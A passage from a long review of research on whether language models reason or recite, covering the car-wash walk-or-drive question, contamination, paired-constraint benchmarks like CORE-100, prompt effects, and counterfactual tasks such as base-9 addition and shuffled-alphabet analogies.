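Even light exposure to problems from a test can raise a model's scores on other questions from that test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were rewritten versions of problems from half of a reasoning test. They included four versions of each problem, in line with the duplication rate they had estimated for programming exercises. On the other half of the test, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the rewritten problems. In a separate experiment, training on texts that were only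 similar in meaning to the test problems made little difference. If car-wash puzzles work the same way, a model trained on several of them might do better on new ones without getting better at inferring constraints elsewhere.

Exposure also tends to grow as a test ages. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a published set of tax-law questions and found more in newer models than in earlier ones. The estimate was about 90 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 94.85 per cent of the questions correctly, and about 30 per cent for GPT-4.1, which answered 85.66 per cent correctly. Gemini 3 Pro is probably also more capable, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in accuracy came from exposure.

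### Models released after the car-wash question spread

If exposure to the viral question taught models the answer, models released since February 2026 should do well on it. In May, Christopher Horrocks tested a range of consumer chat services on a version with a distance of 100 feet (*The Carwash Test, Part II*, 2026), and 21 of 51 runs failed. Three Claude models passed in the mode that lets the model decide how long to reason, but Horrocks could not tell whether they had reasoned better or the question had been in their training data. Mistral's Medium 3.5, which became the default in its chat service in late April, gave no correct answer in any of three modes, while the model it replaced had been right in two of three.

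A recent release does not guarantee exposure, because developers collect much of the training text months before release. Horrocks also scored only the first response in each setting, which is a noisy measure. Wunderlich reports that in Opper's February trial, the model Sonar answered correctly on its first run and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed its first run and then got six of ten right. Some of the apparent changes between March and May could also be due to chance.

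New questions of the same type avoid the problem of the famous wording. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 did best on impossible requests, refusing to go along with 54.8 per cent of them, compared with 44.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 per cent. The newer models did somewhat better but still often failed. However, the researchers had kept requests that made a strong reasoning model fail, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of such requests. A better test of exposure would give both the original question and new equivalents to models whose training text ends before February 2026 and to models whose training text ends later.

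### Open mathematical problems as a limiting case

For most prompts, nobody can be sure that the answer was missing from the training data, but for open mathematical problems we can, because a model cannot recall a complete proof that nobody has written. In 2026, AI models solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A model can still recall known techniques, related theorems and partial results when it solves such a problem. Under the definition Spiesberger and colleagues use, a training text that supplies the key insight counts as a duplicate, so even a new proof may depend on something close to a duplicate. But choosing the right techniques and results and combining them into a correct proof takes much more than repeating a stored answer.

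A model that can do this may still tell someone to walk to the car wash. A mathematical problem states its conditions precisely, whereas the car-wash question omits the condition that matters and includes a misleading cue. Mathematicians also need only one correct proof, and a developer can run many attempts and discard those that fail a check, but someone asking for advice usually gets one answer and acts on it.

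How much a model reasons may also matter. Models reason at length about hard problems but may barely reason about questions that look trivial. In Horrocks's runs, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word with extended reasoning off, and three of them passed with it on. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode after reasoning for two seconds and passed in its expert mode after reasoning for 23 seconds. These are single runs, but they fit the idea that a model can have an ability and not use it on a question that looks easy.

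## Whether constraint failures follow the wording

If memorised phrasing causes the car-wash failure, rewording the question should make it less common. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tested this by rewording the question, changing the distance and removing the constraint. They have since rewritten the paper and dropped several early conclusions. The current version covers 17 models and includes a close study of walk-or-drive questions, a broad set of 500 prompts, and 100 scenarios whose versions differ by only a few words.

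### Three errands in six phrasings

The close study used seven models that can run on a researcher's own machines, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models did not write out an answer. Instead, the researchers started each reply with the label "Final:" and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They combined the two into a score:

s = log P(walk | prompt) − log P(drive | prompt)

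A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a score of zero means the two words are equally probable. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable. The same prompt always gives the same score, so the results don't depend on random variation between answers. However, the models could not write out any reasoning before answering, so the scores show an immediate preference that extended reasoning might reverse.

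The errands were getting a car washed 100 metres away, buying petrol 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Each came in a standard wording and five paraphrases. For the car wash, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings, while GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six. The six models' average scores ranged from 2.2 for Qwen3.5-27B to 13.8 for Qwen3-4B, a score that means odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. Larger models were not reliably less wrong, since Qwen3-14B scored 12.0 and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 4.7.

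Rewording made some difference on the other errands. The six models that failed the car wash question favoured driving in 3 of 36 cases for petrol and 6 of 36 for the tyre. Four of those nine correct answers came from Qwen3-8B on the tyre question, where its preference for walking was weak enough that a small effect of wording could change the answer. Even Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which strongly preferred walking to the tyre shop at short distances, each favoured driving in one of the six phrasings. Six phrasings are a small sample, and all of them kept the distance, so they test whether the failures depend on the familiar sentence but not whether they depend on the distance cue.

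### Distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres

To test the cue itself, Li and colleagues varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a control question about going out for coffee, which had its own seven phrasings. Each point on the curves is averaged over five randomly drawn phrasings.

For coffee, the score should start above zero and fall below it as the distance grows, since walking makes sense for a nearby shop and driving for a distant one. For the car wash, a model that acts on the constraint should favour driving at every distance, so its curve should be roughly flat and stay below zero.

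Across all 21 combinations of model and errand, the curve kept the shape of the coffee-shop curve (correlation r of at least 0.80), and no model produced a flat one. For the car wash, r ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The car-wash curve differed mainly in being lower, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

At 10 metres, Qwen3-14B scored 17.8 for coffee and 11.8 for the car wash. The shortest distance at which it favoured driving was 3 kilometres for coffee and 500 metres for the car wash. It therefore gets the car-wash question wrong at 100 metres and right at 500, although the car has to be there in both cases.

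Because the score is a logarithm, lowering it by a fixed amount divides the odds of walking by a fixed factor. The car-wash errand divided those odds by about seven for GPT-OSS-20B and by more than 20,000 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B still favoured walking at 800 metres because its preference for walking was so strong to begin with. The constraint counted as evidence for driving that a short distance could outweigh, whereas a person who understands the errand would rule out walking at any distance.

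GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly, but its curve had the same shape, with a correlation of 0.92. It passed partly because its initial preference for walking was weak. Its coffee-shop score at 10 metres was only 0.9, and switching to the car-wash errand lowered it to −2.1. Its perfect record on the six phrasings therefore doesn't show that the constraint determined the answer.

The shift is only roughly constant. A correlation shows that two curves rise and fall together, but it doesn't measure the gap between them. The gap was nearly constant for GPT-OSS-20B (1.9 at 10 metres and 2.0 on average) but not for Qwen3-8B (8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average). Some of the gap may also come from the mention of a car rather than from the constraint, because fetching coffee has nothing to do with cars.

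These results fit a shortcut better than a memorised sentence. A memorised sentence would come with a fixed answer, which would not explain why the preference for walking fades smoothly as the distance grows, or why the same pattern appears across three errands and a trip for coffee. A rule that links distance to how people travel predicts both. A memorised template could too if its answer depended on the distance filled in, but it would then be in effect the same rule. The shift also suggests that most of the models took some account of the errand. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-27B on the tyre question, where the average shift was only 0.2.

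In the paper's first version, Li and colleagues replaced parts of the prompt and reported that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. In the current version, those figures match the results of the most extreme replacements, which changed the distance to 100 kilometres and the goal to buying a coffee. With milder replacements, the ratio for the same six models was as low as 1.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, making the goal vaguer had twice the effect of making the distance vaguer. The researchers now use these ratios only as a rough ranking.

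Two further tests used other constraints. In one, a cheaper business could not provide the service the person needed, and the price varied from $0 to $500. In the other, someone had to get a large purchase home, and the distance varied. The curves again resembled their controls, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.94. This time, however, five of six models chose the workable option at every price, and four of six did so at every distance. So a model can respond to a misleading cue in the same graded way and still give good advice if the constraint has enough weight.

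In the broad set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), 19 scenarios come with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0 per cent with the strong cue to 76.1 per cent with the medium one and 84.3 per cent with the weak one. Models relying on a shortcut would improve in the same way, so the rise doesn't show better inference. In the car-wash scenario, for instance, the weak cue is a distance of about two miles, and a model that ignores the constraint would recommend driving that far anyway.

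### Selectivity and paired questions

A model that always answers "drive" would pass every version of the car-wash question. Detecting this requires a paired question, a near-identical prompt in which the constraint no longer applies and the right answer changes. HOB includes such prompts, but many differ too much from the originals. For example, one original is about washing a car before a road trip, and its pair is about collecting a gift card from the car-wash counter for a friend's birthday. A model might answer the two differently because gifts and road trips have different associations.

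Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose paired versions are much closer. The two versions of a scenario differ only in the fact that creates the constraint, and their lengths differ by at most two words. Twenty-two trained annotators who were not authors of the paper checked the scenarios. Five people rated each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of the five preferred the same action and the preferred action changed when the constraint was removed. No rater saw two versions of one scenario in the same round. The researchers fixed their main analyses in advance and gave the prompts to ten models in July 2026, seven times each.

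They score each model by its selectivity. Let C be the action that respects the constraint, such as driving to the car wash. Then

S = P(C | constraint present) − P(C | constraint absent).

A model that always chooses C has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that answers at random. A perfect model scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose C in 100 per cent of its answers when the constraint was present and 18 per cent when it was absent, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

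The last column of the table covers the 16 scenarios in which something must be at the destination, as in the car-wash question.

| Model | P(C), constraint present | P(C), constraint absent | Selectivity | P(C), constraint present, presence scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
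| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The human raters chose C in 97 per cent of cases when the constraint was present and in 10 per cent when it was absent, which gives a selectivity of 0.87. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched this. The human figure is optimistic because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios and dropped any that divided the raters. New raters would probably score lower.

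Every model applied constraints that were not there. In the car-wash example, this would mean advising someone to drive 50 metres to collect a gift card. This does less harm than telling someone to walk to a car wash, but it shows that some correct answers come from a general preference for the more cautious or laborious option. Testing only with the constraint present would hide this preference. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on those tests and ranks first, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 does slightly better than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B when the constraint is present, but worse than both on the paired questions.

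The models missed constraints most often in the presence scenarios, where something had to be at the destination. On average, they chose C in 73 per cent of answers to these, compared with 92 to nearly 100 per cent for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. When the user wanted new tyres fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. Over-application was about as common for presence as for the other kinds. Because the viral question tests an unusually weak area, failures on it are a poor guide to how often these models miss hidden constraints in general.

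Several features of the study limit the result. The models had to choose between two options, whereas when giving real advice they can mention a condition or ask for more information. Claude, an AI model, drafted the scenarios, all in English. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, and Li and colleagues did not test whether more reasoning improves selectivity, so GPT-5.4's low score may partly reflect its default settings. Developers have also released stronger models since July 2026.

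### Prompts that seemed to fix the failure

The first version of the paper reported that adding a small hint to a HOB prompt, such as the words "at the car wash", raised average accuracy from 59.2 to 74.5 per cent. A prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. Li and colleagues took this 15-point gain as a sign that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to infer the constraint.

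CORE-100 tests the idea more carefully by adding one of two clauses to the prompt. One states the condition, and the other has the same length and form but doesn't. The neutral clause changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, so adding words alone did not help. Compared with the neutral clause, stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by 7 at most for the other models. This still fits a failure of inference, because some models respect a condition when they read it but miss it when they have to infer it. However, the benefit is largely confined to models that often miss constraints.

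General instructions did worse. The researchers tried three on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations, breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1, had a statistically significant gain in selectivity after correcting for the number of tests, and that gain was 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions, it barely improved at respecting real constraints and applied absent ones 5 percentage points more often.

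A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied absent constraints 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy when the constraint was present barely changed, so a test that only included such cases would not have revealed the drop in selectivity.

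The instruction to list conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's all-correct accuracy on the whole HOB set from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the gain came from prompts without the constraint, where accuracy rose from 28.4 to 58.2 per cent. On prompts with the constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with, accuracy fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent.

Automated grading can introduce the same bias. HOB used an AI judge that received a description of the constraint along with the answer. To test the effect on CORE-100, the researchers gave a second judge the constraint from the original scenario even when the judge was grading the version without that constraint. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. A judge that saw only the question, the correct answer and the response made no such errors.

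The two studies by Jo need the same caution, because "drive" was always the correct answer. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials when the situation, task, action and result were set out. It did so in 6 of 20 when it was instead given facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and in 19 of 20 with both.

In its written reasoning, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. The structure may have helped because stating the goal makes the model more likely to notice the constraint. However, the description and the final answer could both have come from a preference the model already had.

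In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then put the same structure into the instructions of a working product, an interview coach, which ran to more than 60 lines and included advice such as "Lead with specifics". Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. With the original ten-line instructions, it recommended driving in all 100 trials of a follow-up check.

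Jo attributes the collapse to instructions that make the model state its conclusion before it reasons. One response began "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. But that response came from a separate manual test. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned the constraint, so the models were not reasoning correctly after committing to the wrong answer. The long instructions may instead have distracted them from the errand, but no trial tested this by removing only the conclusion-first advice.

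The study also attributes part of the perfect score to the newer model following the structure more reliably. But it did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the structure, so the model might have answered correctly anyway. The two studies still show that the text around a question can change the answer far more than paraphrasing the question did in *The Model Says Walk*. Since the question itself stayed the same, this effect isn't evidence that memorised phrasing causes the failures.

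### Other kinds of question

Translation changes the wording more than paraphrasing does. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 short puzzles in 20 categories, then repeated the test in Chinese. One category covers hidden physical constraints, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock for boat repairs. The models averaged 40 per cent accuracy in that category in English, and the two oldest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got nothing right.

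Across all 100 puzzles, average accuracy was 66.6 per cent in English and 64.0 per cent in Chinese. If English phrases had triggered the wrong answers, translation should have raised accuracy noticeably. It did for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which improved by 6 points, but most models did slightly worse. This is evidence that memorised English wording did not cause the failures, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that models could learn from text in either language.

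The category figures are uncertain because each category has only five questions. Tang also reports no human scores to confirm that people find the puzzles easy. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question. The reported changes within categories, such as 26.7 and 13.3 points, are possible with three runs of five questions but not with ten runs.

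Models sometimes miss a constraint even when the prompt states the decisive detail. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrapQA, which includes 500 everyday questions with two options. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly on 3.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning on 36.4 per cent. These rates are weak evidence about how models handle hidden constraints, because the prompts state so much of what matters.

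TrapQA has no matched versions of its questions without the constraint, but a few questions happen to show models applying a constraint where it doesn't belong. In one, the payroll office only scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. One model advised giving payroll the original, wrongly applying the agency's requirement to payroll.

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of shortcuts. In their model, a prompt z activates two paths. Each path links a key k, such as "50 metres", with a task t, such as choosing how to travel. Let π be the frequency of a path in the training text, with s marking the shortcut and an asterisk the correct path. Under their assumptions, the odds of the shortcut answer satisfy approximately

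P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)].

The second ratio compares how strongly each path leads to its own answer, and the authors assume it is at least 1. Under this assumption, the model favors the shortcut whenever the shortcut's path was more common in training.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two keys. The distance experiments contradict this assumption, since changing the errand usually shifted the score. A more general version of the theorem allows the prompt to multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut path still dominates if it was more than B² times as common as the other path. This version fits the distance curves better, because a limited shift in the score is a limited change in the odds. However, the researchers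 did not measure training frequencies, so this part of the account remains untested.

The other part of TrapQA casts doubt on a simple frequency explanation. It has 2,925 questions that describe a scientist, add a fact that rules out one of two candidates, and ask which person fits. The models chose the wrong person on 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of them. In 36 to 80 per cent of those errors, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for each candidate. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that links between particular people and particular awards or institutions matter more than fame.

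The salience-bias study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, examines a different cue, the numbers in impossible requests. Wu and colleagues found that models objected less often when these requests contained more numbers, and the trend held within each of their four types of impossibility. But they compared different requests rather than adding numbers to the same one, so other differences may contribute. The result also depends on the grades of an AI judge, which assessed every response.

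GLM-5.1 reportedly went along with the request in 86 per cent of the cases where it had recognised the problem. That figure excludes responses that recognised the problem immediately and refused, and including all refusals lowers it to about 62 per cent, which is still high. Adding an instruction to check feasibility made two models object more often. But every request in the set was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent.

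The table compares the sizes of these studies and shows which of them could detect over-application.

| Test | Questions | Models | Answers per question from each model | Matched versions without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-100 | 100 scenarios, four versions each | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Salience-bias study | 1,145 | 12 | 1 | No |
| BrainBench | 100 | 8 | Probably 3 | No |
| TrapQA, everyday questions | 500 | 4 | 1 | No |
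| Jo's two prompt studies | 1 | 1 in each study | 20 per set of instructions, and 100 in one check | No |

CORE-100 and the salience-bias test rank models differently. Of the four models that took both, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity but avoided the smallest share of impossible requests, only 14.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third on selectivity but avoided the most, at 44.5 per cent. Much of this difference is probably due to the formats, since CORE-100 gives the model a workable option to choose, while an impossible request requires it to challenge the user. Noticing a constraint and being willing to object are separate abilities, so neither score can be used in place of the other.

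Chance variation also complicates comparisons between wordings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each HOB prompt with a constraint ten times. It answered correctly 84.0 per cent of the time, but was right all ten times on only 71.8 per cent of the prompts. Its answers to some prompts therefore varied even though the wording stayed the same, so a study of rewording needs several answers to each version.

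## Counterfactual tasks and the argument from the performance gap

The inverted-gravity test changes the world a question describes, not just the wording. Its logic comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which appeared in 2023 and was published in a conference volume in 2024. Wu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well, changed a condition people normally take for granted, and measured how far accuracy fell.

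### One addition in two worlds

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a world w:

y = f_w(x)

A task's world is the set of conditions under which someone does the task. When the task is adding two numbers, the input is the pair of numbers, and the world includes the number base. The default world has the conditions that apply to most examples in the training text, such as base 10. A counterfactual prompt keeps the task but describes a different world.

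One of their examples is 27 + 62. In base 10, the answer is 89. In base 9, the digits run only from 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so it does the same, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this: 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

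Both sums use column addition and differ only in when to carry. A model that has learned column addition as a general method just has to carry at a different point, while one that has learned which answers usually follow which pairs of numbers will tend to write 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

A model could also get the sum wrong because it ignored the words "base 9". Wu and colleagues therefore pair each changed world with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the two worlds. For addition, they ask which whole number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

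A counterfactual condition may still appear in the training text, because "counterfactual" here only means different from the usual condition. People do write about base 9, for example.

### Eleven tasks and the 2023 results

Besides addition, the tasks include running and writing Python programs. Python normally numbers the items in a list from zero, but in the changed version the numbering starts at one. The model also has to find the subject and verb in English sentences with an unusual word order, place objects when the compass directions have moved, and draw things upside down or on their side. One music task uses retuned guitars and ukuleles, and another uses melodies in keys other than C major. Another task changes a rule of the card game SET. In chess, the knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal. The logic task replaces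 sensible premises with false ones, such as that corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants, and the model judges whether a conclusion follows.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got right when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed condition | Default world | Changed world | Comprehension check in the changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
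| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Two-digit addition | Base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| Two-digit addition | Base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Running Python programs | Numbering from one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Logic | False premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The figures come from 1,000 sums in each base, 113 programs, 400 chess openings and 81 logic problems. Half the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly, but it did little better than chance at judging whether the openings were legal.

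The other 2023 models did worse. In base 9, GPT-3.5 got 9.8 per cent of the sums right, Claude 0.9 per cent and PaLM-2 0.6 per cent, although all three scored above 80 per cent in base 10. These figures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but people still use the argument Wu and colleagues based on them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

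1. The default task and the changed task need the same procedure.
2. The two tasks are equally hard.
3. The model understood the change.
4. Therefore, if accuracy falls, the model's success on the default task depended at least partly on the default conditions.

Each premise can fail, and *Reasoning or Reciting?* discusses several of the ways.

Base-9 addition needs the same procedure as base-10 addition if the solver works column by column. But a solver could also convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, which takes more steps and allows more mistakes. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for melodies. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that does the same could fail at the transposing. They reply that relying on this method may itself show that the model is tied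 to the usual key. That is reasonable, but a model that transposed reliably would have a general skill, even though it started from a memorised tune.

A changed task can be too easy if the model can convert it back to the familiar one. For example, if a logic problem about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model can replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the original problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the high scores on the logic task, so the 16-point drop there may understate how much GPT-4 depended on familiar premises.

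The program-writing task has a different weakness, because many programs work whether numbering starts at zero or one. Over all 164 problems, GPT-4's first attempts passed 87.4 per cent of the time in ordinary Python and 68.2 per cent in the version that numbers from one. Wu and colleagues found a drop more than twice as large, from 82.5 to 40.5 per cent, on the 53 problems for which the ordinary program would fail under the new numbering.

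Wu and colleagues tried to choose counterfactual tasks about as hard as the default ones, but they concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has one more digit to handle than base 10, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. They did not test people for comparison, but they guess that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, and could succeed with enough time to reason and revise.

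Comparing two counterfactual tasks with each other avoids part of this problem. GPT-4 scored 74.0 per cent in base 16 and 56.5 per cent in base 11, even though base 16 ought to be harder because it needs six digits that base 10 lacks. GPT-4 probably did better in base 16 because programmers often use bases 8 and 16, whereas bases 9 and 11 are rare.

The compass task gives an even cleaner contrast, because swapping north with south and swapping east with west are mirror images of each other. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 71 per cent of cases after the north–south swap, but in only 23 per cent after the east–west swap. It passed the comprehension check every time in both. Wu and colleagues point out that plotting tools in several programming languages also flip the vertical axis, so the north–south swap may have been familiar. PaLM-2 even did better with north and south swapped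 (95 per cent) than with the normal compass (84 per cent). Difficulty seems unlikely to explain these differences.

When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 74.0 to 9.1 per cent in base 16. Wu and colleagues also take the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, since a long sum is not much harder to recall than a short one. This result is less convincing, because there are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers and the training text is unlikely to contain most of their sums. The smaller drop may instead come from practice, since a well-practised procedure would also lose less accuracy as columns are added.

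A high score on the comprehension check rules out the simplest explanation for failure on a counterfactual task, that the model missed the new condition. The argument from the performance gap is weaker when that score is low. For example, GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9 per cent of the checks in the changed version of Python, so its 10.6 per cent on full programs shows little about its ability to program. Wu and colleagues answer that some drops, from near-perfect to near-zero, are too large to blame on misunderstanding. They add that passing a check only under the default conditions is itself a sign that the model depends on those conditions.

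A high score on these checks is also limited evidence. Some checks are small versions of the task. The Python check, for example, asks what a short command returns, so a model could fail it because it is bad at working out what code does. Passing also requires applying the new rule only once, whereas a long program may require it on many lines, and a model could revert to the old rule partway through.

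The drawing task shows how this can happen. As a comprehension check, GPT-4 had to add a straight line at the top of the picture. In some cases it put the line where a flipped or rotated picture required it but drew the house upright. It had understood the instruction but applied it to only part of the drawing. The same could happen in an inverted world, where a model might correctly say that loose objects fall upwards and then advise someone to put a bag down on the grass.

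### What the size of the gap measures

Even if all three premises hold, the gap is not the share of answers that the model recited. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that in the default world a model recalls the right answer with probability m, and otherwise uses a general procedure that is right with probability g. In the changed world it has only the procedure. Then

default accuracy = m + (1 − m)g

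changed accuracy = g

gap = m(1 − g).

The gap therefore depends on both how good the general procedure is (g) and how much the model recalls (m). For GPT-4 in base 9, g is 0.386 and the gap is 0.982 − 0.386 = 0.596, which makes m about 0.97.

Wu and colleagues also put worked examples before each question. With 16 examples, GPT-4 scored 99.9 per cent in base 10 and 88.4 per cent in base 9, which reduced the gap from 59.6 to 11.5 points. They stress that a gap remained and that further examples were bringing smaller gains. But under the calculation above, m is now about 0.99, so the estimated share of recalled answers has not fallen. On this estimate, the gap shrank by four-fifths because the general procedure improved.

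This calculation is too simple to be a real estimate. A procedure may also work better in base 10 because the model has practised it there, which would produce a gap without any recalled answers. Still, the calculation shows that a missing gap is weak evidence about how the model does the default task. A model with a perfect general procedure would score the same on the default and counterfactual tasks even if it recited every default answer instead of using the procedure.

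The gap can also be misleading when two models score differently on the standard version of a task. On the guitar task, GPT-4's score fell from 42.5 per cent in the standard tuning to 10.0 per cent in the least familiar one. PaLM-2's score hardly changed, but only because it was 0.8 per cent in the standard tuning.

The measured gap could also be too small. Wu and colleagues think it quite likely that the web contains code for rotated drawings of some of the objects they used. If so, the changed task was partly familiar too, and the model would do worse under conditions that were absent from its training data.

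Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as things that can "co-exist in a continuum", and they do not conclude that the models only recited. On most tasks the models scored above chance in the changed world. Models that did better in the default world usually did better in the changed one, and chords that were hard in the standard tuning tended to be hard in the altered tunings. These correlations suggest, but do not prove, that some skill carries over. Wu and colleagues accept that task-specific habits are useful on familiar tasks, but they think an ideal system should also generalise, much as physicists can work out what would happen in universes unlike our own.

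### The dispute over letter strings

The hardest question for the argument is which part of a task the change disrupts. Researchers have debated this using letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

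In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on most types of these puzzles than the average of 57 undergraduates. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) then reported that GPT-3 did poorly when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet and when they used steps of two letters instead of one.

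Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved to new places, seven of each kind. For each alphabet, they wrote ten puzzles per rule for six rules, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or sorting the letters into order. They also built two alphabets out of symbols. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each puzzle along with the alphabet it used. They also recruited 136 people online, who solved 14 puzzles each.

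Across all the alphabets, people got 75.3 per cent right, GPT-3 48.8 per cent, GPT-4 45.2 per cent and GPT-3.5 35.0 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as soon as letters were moved, and worse still with symbols. The comprehension checks asked for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 93 per cent of the time in every alphabet, so it could read the new order.

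The models' errors also differed from people's. In a sample of wrong answers, 39 per cent of people's followed some other valid rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Some of the models' errors came from using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Those errors are the most direct evidence that the models depend on the default world, but Lewis and Mitchell do not report how common they were.

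In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to count along an unfamiliar list to find each letter's position. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so a model could see the analogy and still fail because it miscounted.

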